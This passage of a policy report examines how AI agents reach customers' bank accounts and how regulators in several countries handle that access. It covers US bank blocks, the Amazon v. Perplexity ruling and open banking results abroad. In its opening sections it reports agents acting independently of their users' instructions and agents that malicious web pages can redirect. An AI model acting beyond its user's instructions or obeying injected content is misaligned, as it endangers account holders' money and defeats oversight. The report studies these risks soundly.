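Other countries set different rules. India's central bank bars account aggregators, the licensed companies that transfer customers' financial data, from asking for or storing bank passwords. Japan passed a law in 2017 that made outside firms register and sign a contract with each bank, so they could no longer access accounts without the bank's agreement. Australia launched its Consumer Data Right without a ban on scraping, although a government-commissioned review in 2022 recommended one wherever the scheme offered a workable alternative. These rules all depend on there being a company that a regulator can license or punish, so they are much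 less effective against a program that customers run themselves.

### The American banks' restrictions

Meta launched Muse in September 2026, and within weeks large US banks were announcing limits on outside agents.

| Firm | Step | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | Limits agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable | CNBC interview, 14 October |
| JPMorgan | Blocks outside agents from client accounts until its own protective tools are ready | Third-quarter results call, October |
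| Citigroup | Bars outside agents from logging in or making transactions, but lets customers share read-only data through certain open banking providers | Press reports by 19 October |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks outside agents from its platforms | Press reports, 22 October |

Madison Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by the news site Axios on 22 October, that major US banks were finding unapproved agents inside customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent a login, which most banks' rules forbid. Some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Many banks could not tell whether the customer had directed an agent's activity, and an executive at one bank said it struggled even to tell an agent with the customer's permission from one that had broken in. Banks were rewriting their terms of service and planning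 how to restore customers' access after an attack.

Evidence on how common these agents are is weak because it comes mostly from unnamed sources who gave no numbers. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Schwab's chief executive said of the agents his firm blocks that "it's not many", according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). Such low counts are hard to interpret because banks have trouble detecting agents.

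The word "unauthorised" also has two meanings in these reports. Banks use it for an agent they have not approved, even if the customer has. A person in the banking industry told Dunya News that transactions could not count as unauthorised if the customer had shared the login. A customer whose agent loses money might therefore hear that the payment was authorised even though the agent was not, which could greatly affect their chance of a refund.

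### Protecting customers or cheap deposits

There is a strong case that blocking protects customers. An agent with a full login can do almost anything in the account, and a malicious web page can redirect it. According to Albu, Bank of America also worries about customers who cannot trace money that an agent has moved. A bank that cannot tell a helpful agent from a hijacked one has little choice in the short run but to refuse both. Citigroup's customers can still share their balances with an app, so the bank has not entirely closed off comparison shopping.

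Blocking arguably protects the banks, which could lose deposits on which they pay no interest. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in such deposits, 16% of their liabilities. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026) attributes the inertia of this money largely to customers rarely shopping for better rates. Mukherjee (2026), in *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money*, argues that banks can no longer count on profiting from that inertia. Albu reports that lenders were warning regulators about agents moving idle deposits while announcing the restrictions. Schwab's chief executive said his reason for blocking was to have "control over authentication and the experience", of which only authentication is about security.

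The three banks may have less than $47 billion a year at stake in the near term. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make a mass movement of deposits unlikely any time soon. If the banks had to pay 3% on only a tenth of the $1.6 trillion, it would cost them about $4.7 billion a year, which is still a substantial reason to prefer customers who are slow to move their money.

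Banks probably want both to prevent fraud and to keep deposits, and a regulator can respond without knowing which motive matters more to executives. Transfers to the customer's own account at another bank offer a fairly good test of a bank's priorities. They usually carry less risk of fraud than payments to strangers, although the bank would need to check that the customer really controls the other account. They also drain the bank's low-interest deposits. A bank would therefore open these transfers to approved agents first if its main concern were fraud, and last if it were deposits. British rules already prioritise these transfers by requiring the largest banks to support sweeping between a customer's own accounts for free. The American limits announced in October did not distinguish them from other payments, though banks acting in a hurry may not have had time to do so.

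A British bank can refuse an unlicensed program that uses a customer's password, but a licensed operator with the customer's consent has a right to use the bank's API.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop inside a customer's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that the Assistant did this without identifying itself and in breach of Amazon's terms, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

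An earlier case seemed to favour Amazon. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against Power Ventures, a company that used Facebook members' accounts with their permission. Under that ruling, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises it, a platform can withdraw a company's access even if users have shared their logins, and a company that continues after a formal warning breaks the hacking law. Amazon had warned Perplexity both before and after Comet's launch. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts, but the appeals court suspended that order while it considered the case.

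On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, explained that the hacking law punishes a person who "accesses" a computer without permission. The Assistant cannot be that person because it is a tool, and Perplexity probably wasn't either, because its servers never contacted Amazon's. That left the customer as the one gaining access, through the browser on the customer's computer, which fetched Amazon's pages. The Assistant sent screenshots of those pages to Perplexity, and Perplexity sent back instructions.

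The court was also wary of Amazon's reading of the hacking law. The law is mainly a criminal statute, and on that reading ordinary shoppers might have become accomplices to a crime by switching on the Assistant. The court was also unimpressed by the evidence of harm. Amazon said the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery option, and Perplexity argued that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the security risks he described.

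Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. The August ruling therefore stands, and the case returns to the district court.

The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called the result legally and technically correct. The court decided only what counts as access under two laws, on the evidence so far. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for a civil wrong, and Amazon can still set terms of service for its customers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that retailers now face agent traffic that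 no statute lets them bar.

If other courts follow the ruling, US banks will find it hard to use the hacking law against a company whose agent runs in a browser on the customer's laptop. They would have a better chance against a company whose own servers log in, as in the Power Ventures case. So the company's legal position could depend on where the browser runs, which makes almost no difference to a customer who has lost money.

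The dispute began when Perplexity chose not to announce that the Assistant was active in the user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser describes itself to a website. Such a label would have let Amazon block the Assistant. If a shop blocks every labelled agent, operators lose their customers there by labelling honestly, so most of the agents that visit it will be unlabelled. An overseer would want agents to be labelled even if the shop wanted to keep them out.

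### How much harm an overseer would miss

Suppose agents carry out 10,000 actions in a week, 60% of them through the API, and banks correctly identify the agent in 90% of those API calls. An overseer can see 5,400 actions, or 54%. The other 4,600 consist of 4,000 actions in browser sessions and 600 API calls in which the bank did not recognise the agent.

If 1% of the visible actions cause harm, the overseer sees 54 harmful actions. If the remaining actions are three times as likely to cause harm, 138 of them do. The overseer therefore sees about 28% of the 192 harmful actions, despite seeing more than half of all actions.

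More generally, if *v* is the visible share of activity and hidden actions are *k* times as risky, the visible share of harm is

v / (v + k(1 − v))

The table keeps *k* at three and changes one thing at a time.

| Case | Activity visible | Harm visible |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 54% | 28% |
| Banks identify every agent that uses the API | 60% | 33% |
| Agents use the API for 80% of actions | 72% | 46% |
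| Agents use the API for only 50% of actions | 45% | 21% |

On these numbers, identifying agents perfectly inside the API achieves much less than drawing more agents into it. Stricter conditions could also backfire. If they drove a sixth of API activity back to browsers, as in the last row, harmful actions would rise from 192 to 210, and the overseer would see only 45 of them instead of 54.

The third row is also optimistic, because it assumes that agents become safer when they move to the API. The operators most willing to move may be the ones that were already careful. If the newly visible actions had always been as safe as the rest of the API traffic, the total harm would not change and the overseer would see only 38% of it. In the original model, the overseer would need to see about 96% of the activity to see 90% of the harm.

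These percentages are invented. Banks that cannot reliably tell agents from people cannot measure the real percentages, and the threefold risk could be too high or too low. Many customers may hand over a password only because their bank offers nothing better. If so, the hidden agents would be no riskier than the visible ones, and the overseer would see 54% of the harm.

### Closing the gap

The European approach was to offer a usable API and restrict other routes, and it needs both parts. If shared logins were banned but the API couldn't do the job, customers could get a useful agent only by breaking the ban. The API would also have to compete with shared logins if they were still allowed, because a login gives an agent everything at once. Madison Mills reports that most US banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it. An agent needs to move money to complete the savings errand,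 which read-only access doesn't allow, so customers who want this done will still be tempted to share a password.

A ban only on password sharing would miss a customer who signs in personally and then lets a browser agent take over. A broader ban on automated use of the pages could block accessibility software that disabled customers rely on. A compromise suggested by the European fallback is to let agents use the pages if they identify themselves, and to forbid banks from refusing them merely for doing so. That would remove the penalty for disclosure in the Perplexity case, but banks would have to admit agents through a route where they have few ways to limit what an agent does.

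Detection would help with operators that ignore such a rule, but agents are hard to identify reliably when they are rare. Suppose a bank has a million sessions a day and agents run 1% of them. A detector that catches 90% of agent sessions and wrongly flags 1% of human sessions would flag 9,000 agent sessions and 9,900 human ones. Locking out every flagged session would block more people than agents, so the bank would do better to ask for extra confirmation when a flagged session tries something risky. Even a perfect detector would show only that software was in control, and the bank would still have to find out whether the customer wanted it there.

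Controls on the payment itself work however the agent gained access. The £10,000 has to leave through the bank's payment system, where the bank can still delay it or ask for confirmation. If half of the hidden harm in the calculation involved payments from bank accounts, the bank would have a chance to check 123 of the 192 harmful actions, or 64%, instead of 54, though it would not catch them all. Confirmation gives little protection if the agent controls the phone on which the customer confirms. Payment controls also don't stop an agent from copying three years of transactions or recommending a bad mortgage.

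Duties on agent operators also cover those harms. The law could require a company that offers agents to label them, keep logs and stop them when a customer or regulator withdraws permission, whether the agent uses an API or a browser. In Britain a company that reads customers' payment accounts as a business generally needs authorisation, however its software gets access. A browser company might reply, as Perplexity did, that the customer is the one using the account. Lawmakers could close that gap by placing the duty on whoever supplies the agent, regardless of who "accesses" the account. A handful of large companies may well supply most of the agents that ordinary people use, and companies such as Meta have a lot to lose from a fine.

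Operator duties would have the least effect on criminals and on open-source agents that people run at home. In those cases, the bank's checks on money leaving the account may be the only control left, and they would have to work without any information about the agent.

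## Results of open banking in the United Kingdom and the European Union

Agents will switch from shared passwords to an API only if the API works well enough to complete their tasks. Britain and the EU have spent most of a decade trying to make banks provide such APIs. To expose banks to more competition, both gave licensed companies the right to access payment accounts from 2018. Britain's competition authority also made the nine largest banks fund a single body and use a single standard. The EU set legal requirements in PSD2 and left the interface standards to industry.

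### Nine banks and one standard

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated retail banking and concluded in 2016 that the largest banks did not have to work hard enough to win and keep customers. It issued its order in 2017. The head of the implementation body, Open Banking Limited, was called the trustee and needed the CMA's approval. Under the Payment Services Regulations, smaller banks must also give licensed companies access, but they may use a different standard.

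Having one body in charge made awkward interfaces easier to fix. At first, customers who tried to share account data on their phone were often sent to the bank's website, where they had to type login details they rarely used. The implementation body made the nine banks send customers to the bank's app instead, so they could approve the request with a fingerprint. It also published guidelines on which screens a bank could show during this process, so a provider with a complaint could cite a specific rule.

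The United Kingdom's rollout of open banking was slow. Five of the nine banks needed extra time when the scheme started in January 2018, and the Competition and Markets Authority did not declare its roadmap complete until September 2024.

### Why Europe has several standards

PSD2 and its technical rules required a bank's interface to let providers identify themselves, give them the account data that customers could see online, and work as well as the bank's own pages. The rules did not prescribe the messages that banks and providers would exchange, partly to avoid tying everyone to one technology.

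Banks in different countries already had their own shared systems and login methods, and groups of banks wrote specifications to fit them. The Berlin Group, whose members come from banks and payment firms across Europe, produced the most widely used specification. French banks developed STET, Polish banks developed PolishAPI, and the large Irish banks adopted the British standard.

A provider could need different software for two banks that followed the same specification. The Berlin Group's specification, for example, lets a bank choose whether customers approve a request on its website, in its app or by entering their login details through the provider. Companies such as Tink and Plaid now sell a single connection to many banks, which spares app developers most of this work.

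### A working API that customers abandon

A bank whose API is always available can still deter many customers from connecting their accounts to a rival's service by adding screens to the process. If each screen puts off 10% of the people who reach it, 810 out of 1,000 people will complete a process with two screens, but only about 590 will complete one with five.

The EBA published an opinion in June 2020 on the obstacles providers faced. Banks were making customers type in their account numbers by hand or authenticate more often than necessary, and some made providers complete extra registrations. In 2021 the EBA told national authorities to get the remaining obstacles removed, but they did not succeed everywhere. The Council of the EU (2026), which represents national governments, acknowledges in the final compromise text of the new payment rules that providers are "still exposed to many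 unjustified obstacles" and that supervisors remained unsure what counted as one.

It was also hard to prove that slow replies broke the rules. A bank whose API answered every request in 29 seconds would never trigger PSD2's 30-second test for a failed API. It would probably breach the separate duty to make the API perform as well as the bank's own website, but a supervisor would need comparable figures for both to show it.

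### What the figures cover

| Measure | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Users | About 17 million, according to the FCA | No reliable total |
| Payments | 224 million in 2024, according to Open Banking Limited | No reliable total |
| API reliability | Average availability at the nine banks usually above 99%, according to Open Banking Limited | Each bank publishes its own quarterly figures |
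| Approved companies | More than 100 outside firms with live services | More than 300 outside firms, plus the banks, which need no separate approval |
| Cost | No independently checked total | About €2.2 billion to build the interfaces, by a European Commission estimate from 2023 |

The Council of the EU acknowledges a "data gap" that prevents effective measurement of how many people use open banking in the Union. So after seven years of detailed duties, nobody can say with confidence whether a country where the interfaces improved also gained users.

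In the United Kingdom, Open Banking Limited counted one million users in January 2020 and ten million in July 2024. The count comes from the banks, so a person who connects accounts at two banks can appear twice, and the true share of adults may be somewhat lower than the FCA's figure of one in three. The count also doesn't distinguish someone who lets a lender view their account once from someone who pays bills through open banking every week.

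Open banking payments in the United Kingdom have grown quickly from a low base. They rose by 72% in 2024, from 130 million in 2023, and reached 31 million in March 2025 alone. But Britons make roughly two billion debit card payments a month. Many open banking payments go to the tax authority, to credit card companies or to another of the customer's own accounts. Shoppers have less reason to use them because cards offer better protection when goods don't arrive.

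An average availability of 99% can also conceal one unreliable bank. If eight banks' APIs are available 99.9% of the time and a ninth bank's is available 95% of the time, the simple average is still about 99.4%, but the ninth bank's customers lose the service for 36 hours in a 30-day month. An overseer who wanted agents to stay on the API would have to check each bank's availability, because customers are most tempted to hand over a password when the API is down.

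The nine British banks paid for the central body and their own systems, and estimates of what they spent on their own systems come mostly from the banks themselves. The European figure covers only the initial building work. These figures do not allow a fair comparison of cost per user.

The single standard is probably only one reason for Britain's better record. Britain also has one main regulator for the field, a concentrated banking market and instant transfers that have been free for most customers since 2008. Not all euro-area banks had to offer instant transfers until October 2025, so a shop in Spain, for example, had less reason to accept payment from a bank account if the money might not arrive until the next day.

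### Trouble at the implementation body

The British trustee had unusual independence because the job was to carry out the order even if the banks objected. The nine banks funded the work but were not supposed to direct it. The CMA monitored whether the standards were delivered more closely than how the organisation was run.

After complaints from inside the organisation, the CMA commissioned an independent investigation by Alison White. Her report, published in October 2021, found serious failings in corporate governance, treatment of staff and handling of conflicts of interest. The trustee, Imran Gulamhuseinwala, resigned. A later review for the CMA concluded that the CMA should have built in stronger checks from the start.

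Open Banking Limited continued under new leadership, with independent directors on its board. In 2022 the Treasury and three regulators formed a joint committee to plan a permanent successor, and the government later put the FCA in charge. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers and the FCA replace the competition order with lasting rules, including rules for the body that sets the standards, which regulators have called the "Future Entity". In the meantime, the nine banks continue to fund Open Banking Limited.

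The long-term rules must settle questions the order left open, such as who pays when hundreds of firms use a system that nine of them fund. The FCA is also working on open finance. It has named mortgages and small-business lending as early uses, and it aims in its roadmap to have the regulatory foundations of a first scheme in place by the end of 2027. Its plans include agents, but the existing framework was designed for apps.

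A regime for AI agents modelled on the British one would have the same governance problem, and it would be harder to manage. Open Banking Limited writes the standard, runs the directory and monitors the banks' performance. If it also listed AI models and could mark one as inactive, a dispute within the company could affect thousands of agents.

### A list that ends at the licence

Assessments of competition tend to omit whether supervisors learned who was accessing customers' accounts. Britain did fairly well on this because of the FCA's register and the directory of apps, and the EU has its national registers. Both systems are clearly better than anonymous screen scraping.

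A list of licensed companies does not include everyone who ends up with the data. European rules allow a licensed company to collect a customer's transaction data and pass it, with consent, to another firm that provides the service. If one such company supplies ten budgeting apps and an AI agent, the bank's log shows only that company, and a supervisor has to ask it for the other eleven names.

The new EU rules would narrow this gap. Providers would have to tell the bank the purpose of each consent, including whether the data is for the customer's own benefit or for transmission to a third party. A bank could then at least count the consents that involve sending data to third parties, but it would not know whether an AI agent received the data.

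### No baseline for fraud or misuse

Nobody has shown that open banking reduced fraud, because fraud was not properly measured under screen scraping, the practice it replaced. A fair test would compare licensed API access with screen scraping at the same banks, for similar customers. Scrapers did not identify themselves, so the banks could not reliably count scraping sessions or calculate the losses per session.

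PSD2 also introduced strong customer authentication, including for payments unrelated to open banking. The EBA and the European Central Bank have found lower fraud rates on card payments that used it than on those that did not. This is decent evidence for authenticating customers, but it does not show whether licensed providers are safer than unlicensed ones. British figures on reimbursing tricked customers are similarly limited because they cover bank transfers in general.

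Misuse of data is even harder to measure because customers may never notice it. A rise in complaints may reflect worse conduct, more users or a better complaints form. For AI agents, the lesson is to record a baseline before any mandate begins, including traffic that banks suspect is automated.

### Forcing a bank to improve

British authorities had more power than their EU counterparts to deal with poor interfaces, at least at the nine banks. Open Banking Limited collected performance data and compared each bank with the standard, and the CMA could issue formal directions to those that fell behind, which it did several times. For most of the scheme's life, the CMA could not fine a bank for breaching the order and would have had to go to court. Parliament gave it the power to impose fines in 2024, when the work was nearly over.

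In the EU, a national authority could withdraw a bank's exemption from keeping a fallback for its API. The threat was real, but withdrawing the exemption restored the access route that APIs were supposed to replace. National authorities also differed in how strictly they enforced the rules. No single EU authority enforces open banking, so a provider with customers in ten countries might have to bring the same complaint to ten supervisors.

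### The EU's new payment rules

A reform of PSD2 is close to becoming law. The European Parliament and the Council announced a provisional deal on 27 November 2025, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The deal splits PSD2 into a directly applicable Payment Services Regulation, which will cover conduct, including open banking, and a new directive, PSD3, which will cover licensing.

Parliament's economic committee approved the regulation in May 2026 by 50 votes to 2, with two abstentions (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The Council adopted both texts on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. Berryman (2026) notes in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that neither text was law at that stage, because Parliament's second reading, signature and publication were still to come.

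Banks will then have more than a year to prepare. Huertas, Schwerdtfeger and Schmidt (2026), in *The PSR and PSD3 move forward*, expect both laws to apply 21 months after they enter into force. *Ue*, an Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor news report on the Council's vote, gives 18 to 21 months from publication for the regulation. If the laws are published early in 2027, most of the duties would apply from the second half of 2028. The EBA also has to write detailed standards, most of them within 12 to 18 months of entry into force.

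The reform addresses many of PSD2's weaknesses. Most banks will have to offer a dedicated interface that works at least as well as the one their customers use and shows the same account data. They must publish quarterly performance figures for both interfaces, which should make it easier to identify a bank that takes 29 seconds to reply. The law will also list prohibited obstacles, but the list is not exhaustive, so obstacles it does not name can also be prohibited.

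In return, providers can no longer access accounts without identifying themselves. The Council of the EU does not want screen scraping without proper identification to happen "in any circumstances". The ban applies to regulated providers, so it leaves the problem of AI agents that people run at home largely unsolved.

Several other provisions would affect agents, although the drafters were thinking mainly of apps:

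- **Refusals.** A bank may restrict a provider over suspected fraud only case by case, on objective and verifiable grounds. A blanket block on outside agents, of the kind American banks announced in October 2026, would be hard to justify against a licensed provider.
- **Consent dashboards.** Customers will be able to see which providers have continuing access to their accounts and withdraw it in one place at each bank. The bank must promptly tell the provider. Someone with accounts at four banks will still have four dashboards.
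- **Spending limits.** Customers can cap what leaves by each payment method. If they raise a cap remotely, the increase takes effect after four hours by default, which gives them time to notice that somebody has tricked them. It could give them the same chance with a hijacked agent.
- **Night work.** Planned maintenance should normally take place between midnight and 6 am, with a month's notice. People are mostly asleep then. A savings agent that acts at 02:14 may find the door shut.

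The reform does less for standing authority. The free right of access covers single payments and standing orders, but the terms of a standing order are fixed in advance, so an agent cannot use one to move an amount it decides on later. The Council's text gives variable recurring payments as an example of a "premium" service that a bank and a provider may arrange by contract, with compensation. In contrast, Britain's largest banks must support these payments free for sweeping.

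Banks may offer providers other interfaces besides the dedicated one but don't have to, and any extra interface must meet the same security conditions. An MCP server for licensed providers would seem to qualify, though the text doesn't mention agents. The bank could then decide who uses it, which is roughly how banks' MCP servers work now.

National authorities will remain responsible for enforcement. Under the regulation, they are to find enough resources, monitor the market and impose sanctions, with the EBA coordinating. Their record under PSD2 is a reason for caution, but better data and a clearer list of obstacles should at least make weak enforcement harder to justify.

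### The plan to withdraw FIDA

The new payment rules cover only payment accounts. In June 2023 the European Commission also proposed a Financial Data Access Regulation (FIDA) to let customers share data from savings, investments, insurance and pensions. Companies that wanted the data would have needed a licence, and the firms holding it could have charged reasonable compensation. Industry-run schemes would have set the technical standards. FIDA covered only access to data, so it would not have given an agent the right to move a pension, even with the customer's consent.

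*Financial data access regulation retained in EU Commission's final work program* (Comte, 2025) reported that an earlier draft of the Commission's 2025 work programme had marked FIDA for withdrawal because it might be too cumbersome for banks and technology companies. A newsletter on the leaked draft, *European Commission's Annual Work Programme*, described a conflict between FIDA and the Commission's aim of simplifying regulation. The Commission kept FIDA in the final version.

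On 4 November 2026, the European Commission proposed in its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) to withdraw proposed laws that had failed to win enough support in Parliament and the Council, including FIDA. According to Domain Brief's *Die EU-Kommission will den Entwurf zum Zugang zu Finanzdaten zurückziehen* (2026), the Commission included FIDA because negotiators had not met since June 2025 and it saw no prospect of a majority in the Council. It intends to withdraw the proposal within six months, and FIDA remains formally pending until then.

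Banks and insurers had raised serious objections to the cost, the loss of commercial confidentiality and the security risk of opening so many systems. Payment accounts are fairly alike, but a pension and a home insurance policy have almost no data fields in common, so the standards would have been harder to write than PSD2's. In *Neustart für Open Finance* (2026), the association of German cooperative banks (BVR) welcomed the withdrawal as an opportunity for open finance. Voluntary schemes could start with products from which both sides expect to profit.

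Nolan (2026), in *AI's Back Door to Finance*, fears that large American technology firms would gain most. He imagines two assistants that promise to find customers better products, one owned by a small European company and the other by a platform with hundreds of millions of users. Without a legal right to the data, each has to negotiate access with the firms that hold it, and a large insurer has far more reason to deal with the platform. He cites the November 2026 launch of Perplexity's financial assistant in 17 European countries, in partnership with Plaid, as a sign of what existing access rights allow.

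The same fear had been used against FIDA. During the negotiations, lawmakers moved to exclude the largest platforms from its access rights because they worried that a company such as Google would combine people's financial data with the other data it held about them. The exclusion would have favoured Nolan's small company, since without it a large platform could have had both the legal right to the data and the customers. His argument is therefore strongest against withdrawing a FIDA amended to include the exclusion, but the Council showed little sign of passing that version.

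Nolan also cites the Commission's estimate that opening up financial data would bring benefits of €4.6 billion to €12.4 billion a year. The estimate dates from 2023, before agents could do much with the data, so the true figure might be higher. But the Commission also proposed the law it was assessing, and the missing data on PSD2 makes it hard to check how accurate such forecasts are.

Withdrawing FIDA deprives regulators of the proposed licence and its conditions as means of oversight. It also removes an unusual enforcement power. Article 18 would have let financial authorities order the removal of online content, make hosting companies block access and have an offender's domain deleted. These steps would have been allowed only if no other measure worked, consumers faced serious harm and the step was proportionate. CENTR, the association of European domain registries, criticised such powers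 as double regulation. The EU's cryptocurrency law already contains similar ones. The Article 18 powers could have been useful against an agent operator that ignored a ban and had no licence to revoke.

Customers can still ask for their own data under EU privacy law and have it sent to another company where technically feasible. The firm holding the data normally has a month to respond. A person changing pension provider may be able to wait that long, but an agent comparing today's prices would probably go back to asking for the customer's password.

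## Results in Australia, Brazil, India and the United States

Australia already has a law like FIDA, which the EU is giving up. The Consumer Data Right (CDR), which Parliament passed in 2019, lets customers share data from several industries. The big banks had to start sharing data in July 2020, and energy retailers and non-bank lenders came later.

### Australia's costly start

Under Australia's highly detailed scheme, the Treasury writes the rules and a government unit called the Data Standards Body specifies the technical format. The competition regulator, the ACCC, accredits companies that want to receive data and enforces the rules together with the privacy regulator. Banks must also publish details of their products in a standard format, so an agent can compare savings rates without reading web pages.

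The consultant Heidi Richards held 26 interviews with companies and agencies for the Australian Treasury's *Consumer Data Right Compliance Costs Review* (2023). She found that firms required to share data had each spent anywhere from less than A$1 million to well over A$100 million. In 2018 the government had expected the whole banking sector to spend about A$87 million a year.

Accenture's *CDR Strategic Review* (2024) put the banks' spending since 2018 at about A$1.5 billion, or A$250 million a year over six years, almost three times the forecast. The banks' trade association commissioned the review, but Richards, who was working for the government, also concluded that costs had far exceeded the estimates.

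Frequent changes to the standards caused much of the expense. The scheme went through 20 versions of its standards and more than 100 formal change proposals in about three and a half years. One bank told Richards that "open banking can break anything", so even a small change meant testing systems across the whole bank. Banks also had to build for rare cases, such as closed accounts and customers who did not bank online.

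Accenture found that only 0.31% of Australian bank customers were sharing data through the Consumer Data Right (CDR) at the end of 2023. More than half of sharing arrangements had ended or lapsed during that year, according to iTnews' *Only 0.31 percent of bank customers using CDR*. One mid-sized firm told Richards that it had only one active consent.

Most banks supplied data but did not use other banks' data, so they had little reason to notice errors in it. The companies that depended on the data complained about its quality and about slow responses. The poor data led to poor apps, so customers had little reason to sign up.

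The Australian government announced a "reset" of the Consumer Data Right in August 2024. The Data Standards Body made an average of 16 change decisions a year from 2020 to 2023, then seven in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to its *Regulatory Data Standards Development Reforms* (2026). New rules also narrowed the data that banks must share. For non-bank lenders, the rules cut the required history from seven years to two and made sharing voluntary for niche products such as reverse mortgages, as AFIA's *Government finalises Consumer Data Right rules for non-bank lenders* explains.

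Use has since grown quickly. The ACCC counted more than 1.3 million users in July 2026, up about 135% in a year, according to Retail Banker International's *Australia adds non-bank lenders to CDR framework*. Still, only about one Australian in twenty uses the scheme. The simplification may not explain all of the growth, because companies were also launching new services during that time. The largest non-bank lenders began sharing customers' data in November 2026, according to the Consumer Data Right website.

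Australia's Consumer Data Right (CDR) still does not let outside companies act for customers. In August 2024, Parliament passed a law on "action initiation", which would let accredited companies send instructions such as making a payment or closing an account. By May 2026, the minister had not designated any actions for the law to cover, and officials had not written the necessary rules or standards (Harrison, 2026, *Australia opens the next chapter of consumer data rights*). Account switching is the most likely first use. For now, an Australian savings agent can use the CDR to find a better account but not to move the money there.

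Harrison also reports that Ian Oppermann of the ACCC said screen scraping "can still be easier" than complying with the CDR. Screen scraping also lets an agent move money.

Australian supervisors have good information about the banks. The ACCC publishes performance data, updated daily, and keeps a public schedule of known faults in each bank's data sharing. It has also fined several banks. The largest fine was A$792,000, against Commonwealth Bank for allegedly failing to offer data sharing to some business customers, according to Broker News' *ACCC hits CBA with $792k penalty over CDR breaches*. The fine probably matters less than the publicity to a bank that may have spent more than A$100 million on the scheme.

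These penalties show that the ACCC makes banks share data, but not how well it controls the companies that receive it. The ACCC can suspend a company's accreditation or deactivate a single app.

### Brazil's central bank and Pix

Brazil's central bank introduced open banking in phases during 2021. In February the largest banks published standard information about their accounts and fees. Customers could share their own data from August, and from October outside companies could start payments through Pix, the instant payment system the central bank had launched in 2020. The scheme later added investments, insurance and other products, and was renamed Open Finance.

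In Brazil, the largest banks have to take part, and since 2025 so do other institutions with more than five million customers. Smaller firms can choose whether to join, but any firm that wants to receive customer data must also supply it. Banks therefore have a direct interest in good data, because they use their rivals' data to decide whom to lend to. Australian banks had no such interest while they only supplied data.

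Brazilians had given 62 million active consents by January 2025. One person can give several, so the number of users is lower, but the scheme is still far larger than Australia's. The duty to supply data in return may be one reason. Other possible reasons are that most Brazilian adults already used Pix, and that digital banks such as Nubank could ask tens of millions of customers for consent inside an app. Brazil has no well-known counterpart to the Richards review, so it is hard to say whether its banks spent less per user.

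Pix reaches almost everyone, which makes open banking more useful. It carried about 64 billion payments in 2024. A company that initiates payments in Brazil doesn't have to persuade shops to accept a new method, whereas British companies do.

At first, customers had to approve each payment in their bank's app. Since February 2025 they have been able to link an account to a digital wallet once and then approve payments on their phone, for example with a fingerprint, but a person must still be present. For "smart transfers" between their own accounts, customers can approve the terms in advance and let a provider move the money later. This would suit the savings agent once the new account is open, as sweeping would in Britain.

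Brazil's central bank licenses the companies that start payments, runs the Pix payment system and supervises the banks, so it can act at several points. Criminals used login details obtained from an employee of C&M Software, which connects smaller institutions to Pix, to steal more than R$500 million from accounts that institutions held at the central bank. In July 2025, the central bank responded by ordering C&M to disconnect its clients, and it suspended from Pix several firms that had received stolen money. C&M resumed part of its service within days.

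This case is more useful to an overseer of agents than the failure of Kevin in Lithuania, because it involved misuse of access. The thieves had valid credentials, so licensing and identification did not keep them out. The central bank could disconnect a compromised company quickly, but only after the money had gone. The disconnection also interrupted Pix for customers of institutions that had done nothing wrong.

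### India's consent intermediaries

India separates permission to read an account from permission to pay from it. Companies called account aggregators handle the first. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, licenses them, and the system has been in use since 2021. Suppose a lender wants to see an applicant's statements from three banks:

1. The lender sends its request to an aggregator, stating which data it wants, for what purpose and for how long.
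2. The aggregator shows the request to the customer. If the customer agrees, it creates a signed consent record.
3. The aggregator sends the record to the three banks. Each bank checks it and encrypts the data so that only the lender can read it.
4. The aggregator passes the encrypted data to the lender. It cannot read the data and may not keep it.

An Indian aggregator is a different chokepoint from a bank API. It sees the permissions a customer has given across many banks, but not the contents of any account. A British bank sees every request a provider makes to it and the data involved, but not requests to other banks. If a customer with four banks shares data from all of them with three companies, the British system has 12 permissions spread over four banks. An aggregator could show the customer three requests on one screen and let them cancel each one there.

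The aggregator also holds no deposits, because its licence bars it from other lines of business. Unlike the American banks that block agents, it doesn't lose money when a customer moves to a better savings account.

A failure at one aggregator can interrupt access to many banks at once. A customer who uses two aggregators has two lists of permissions. Cancelling a permission does not retrieve data that a lender already holds. Because an aggregator cannot read the data, it would notice that an agent had requested far more than its task needed only if the request itself looked excessive.

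Only firms that a financial regulator supervises can receive data through aggregators. A general-purpose AI company would therefore need a licence or a regulated partner.

India's central bank requires regulated firms that take data from the system to supply data to it as well. The finance ministry said in September 2025 that about 112 million people had linked accounts to an aggregator, and that 2.2 billion accounts could be linked. These figures do not measure how many people went on to use the links.

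### Agents on India's payment system

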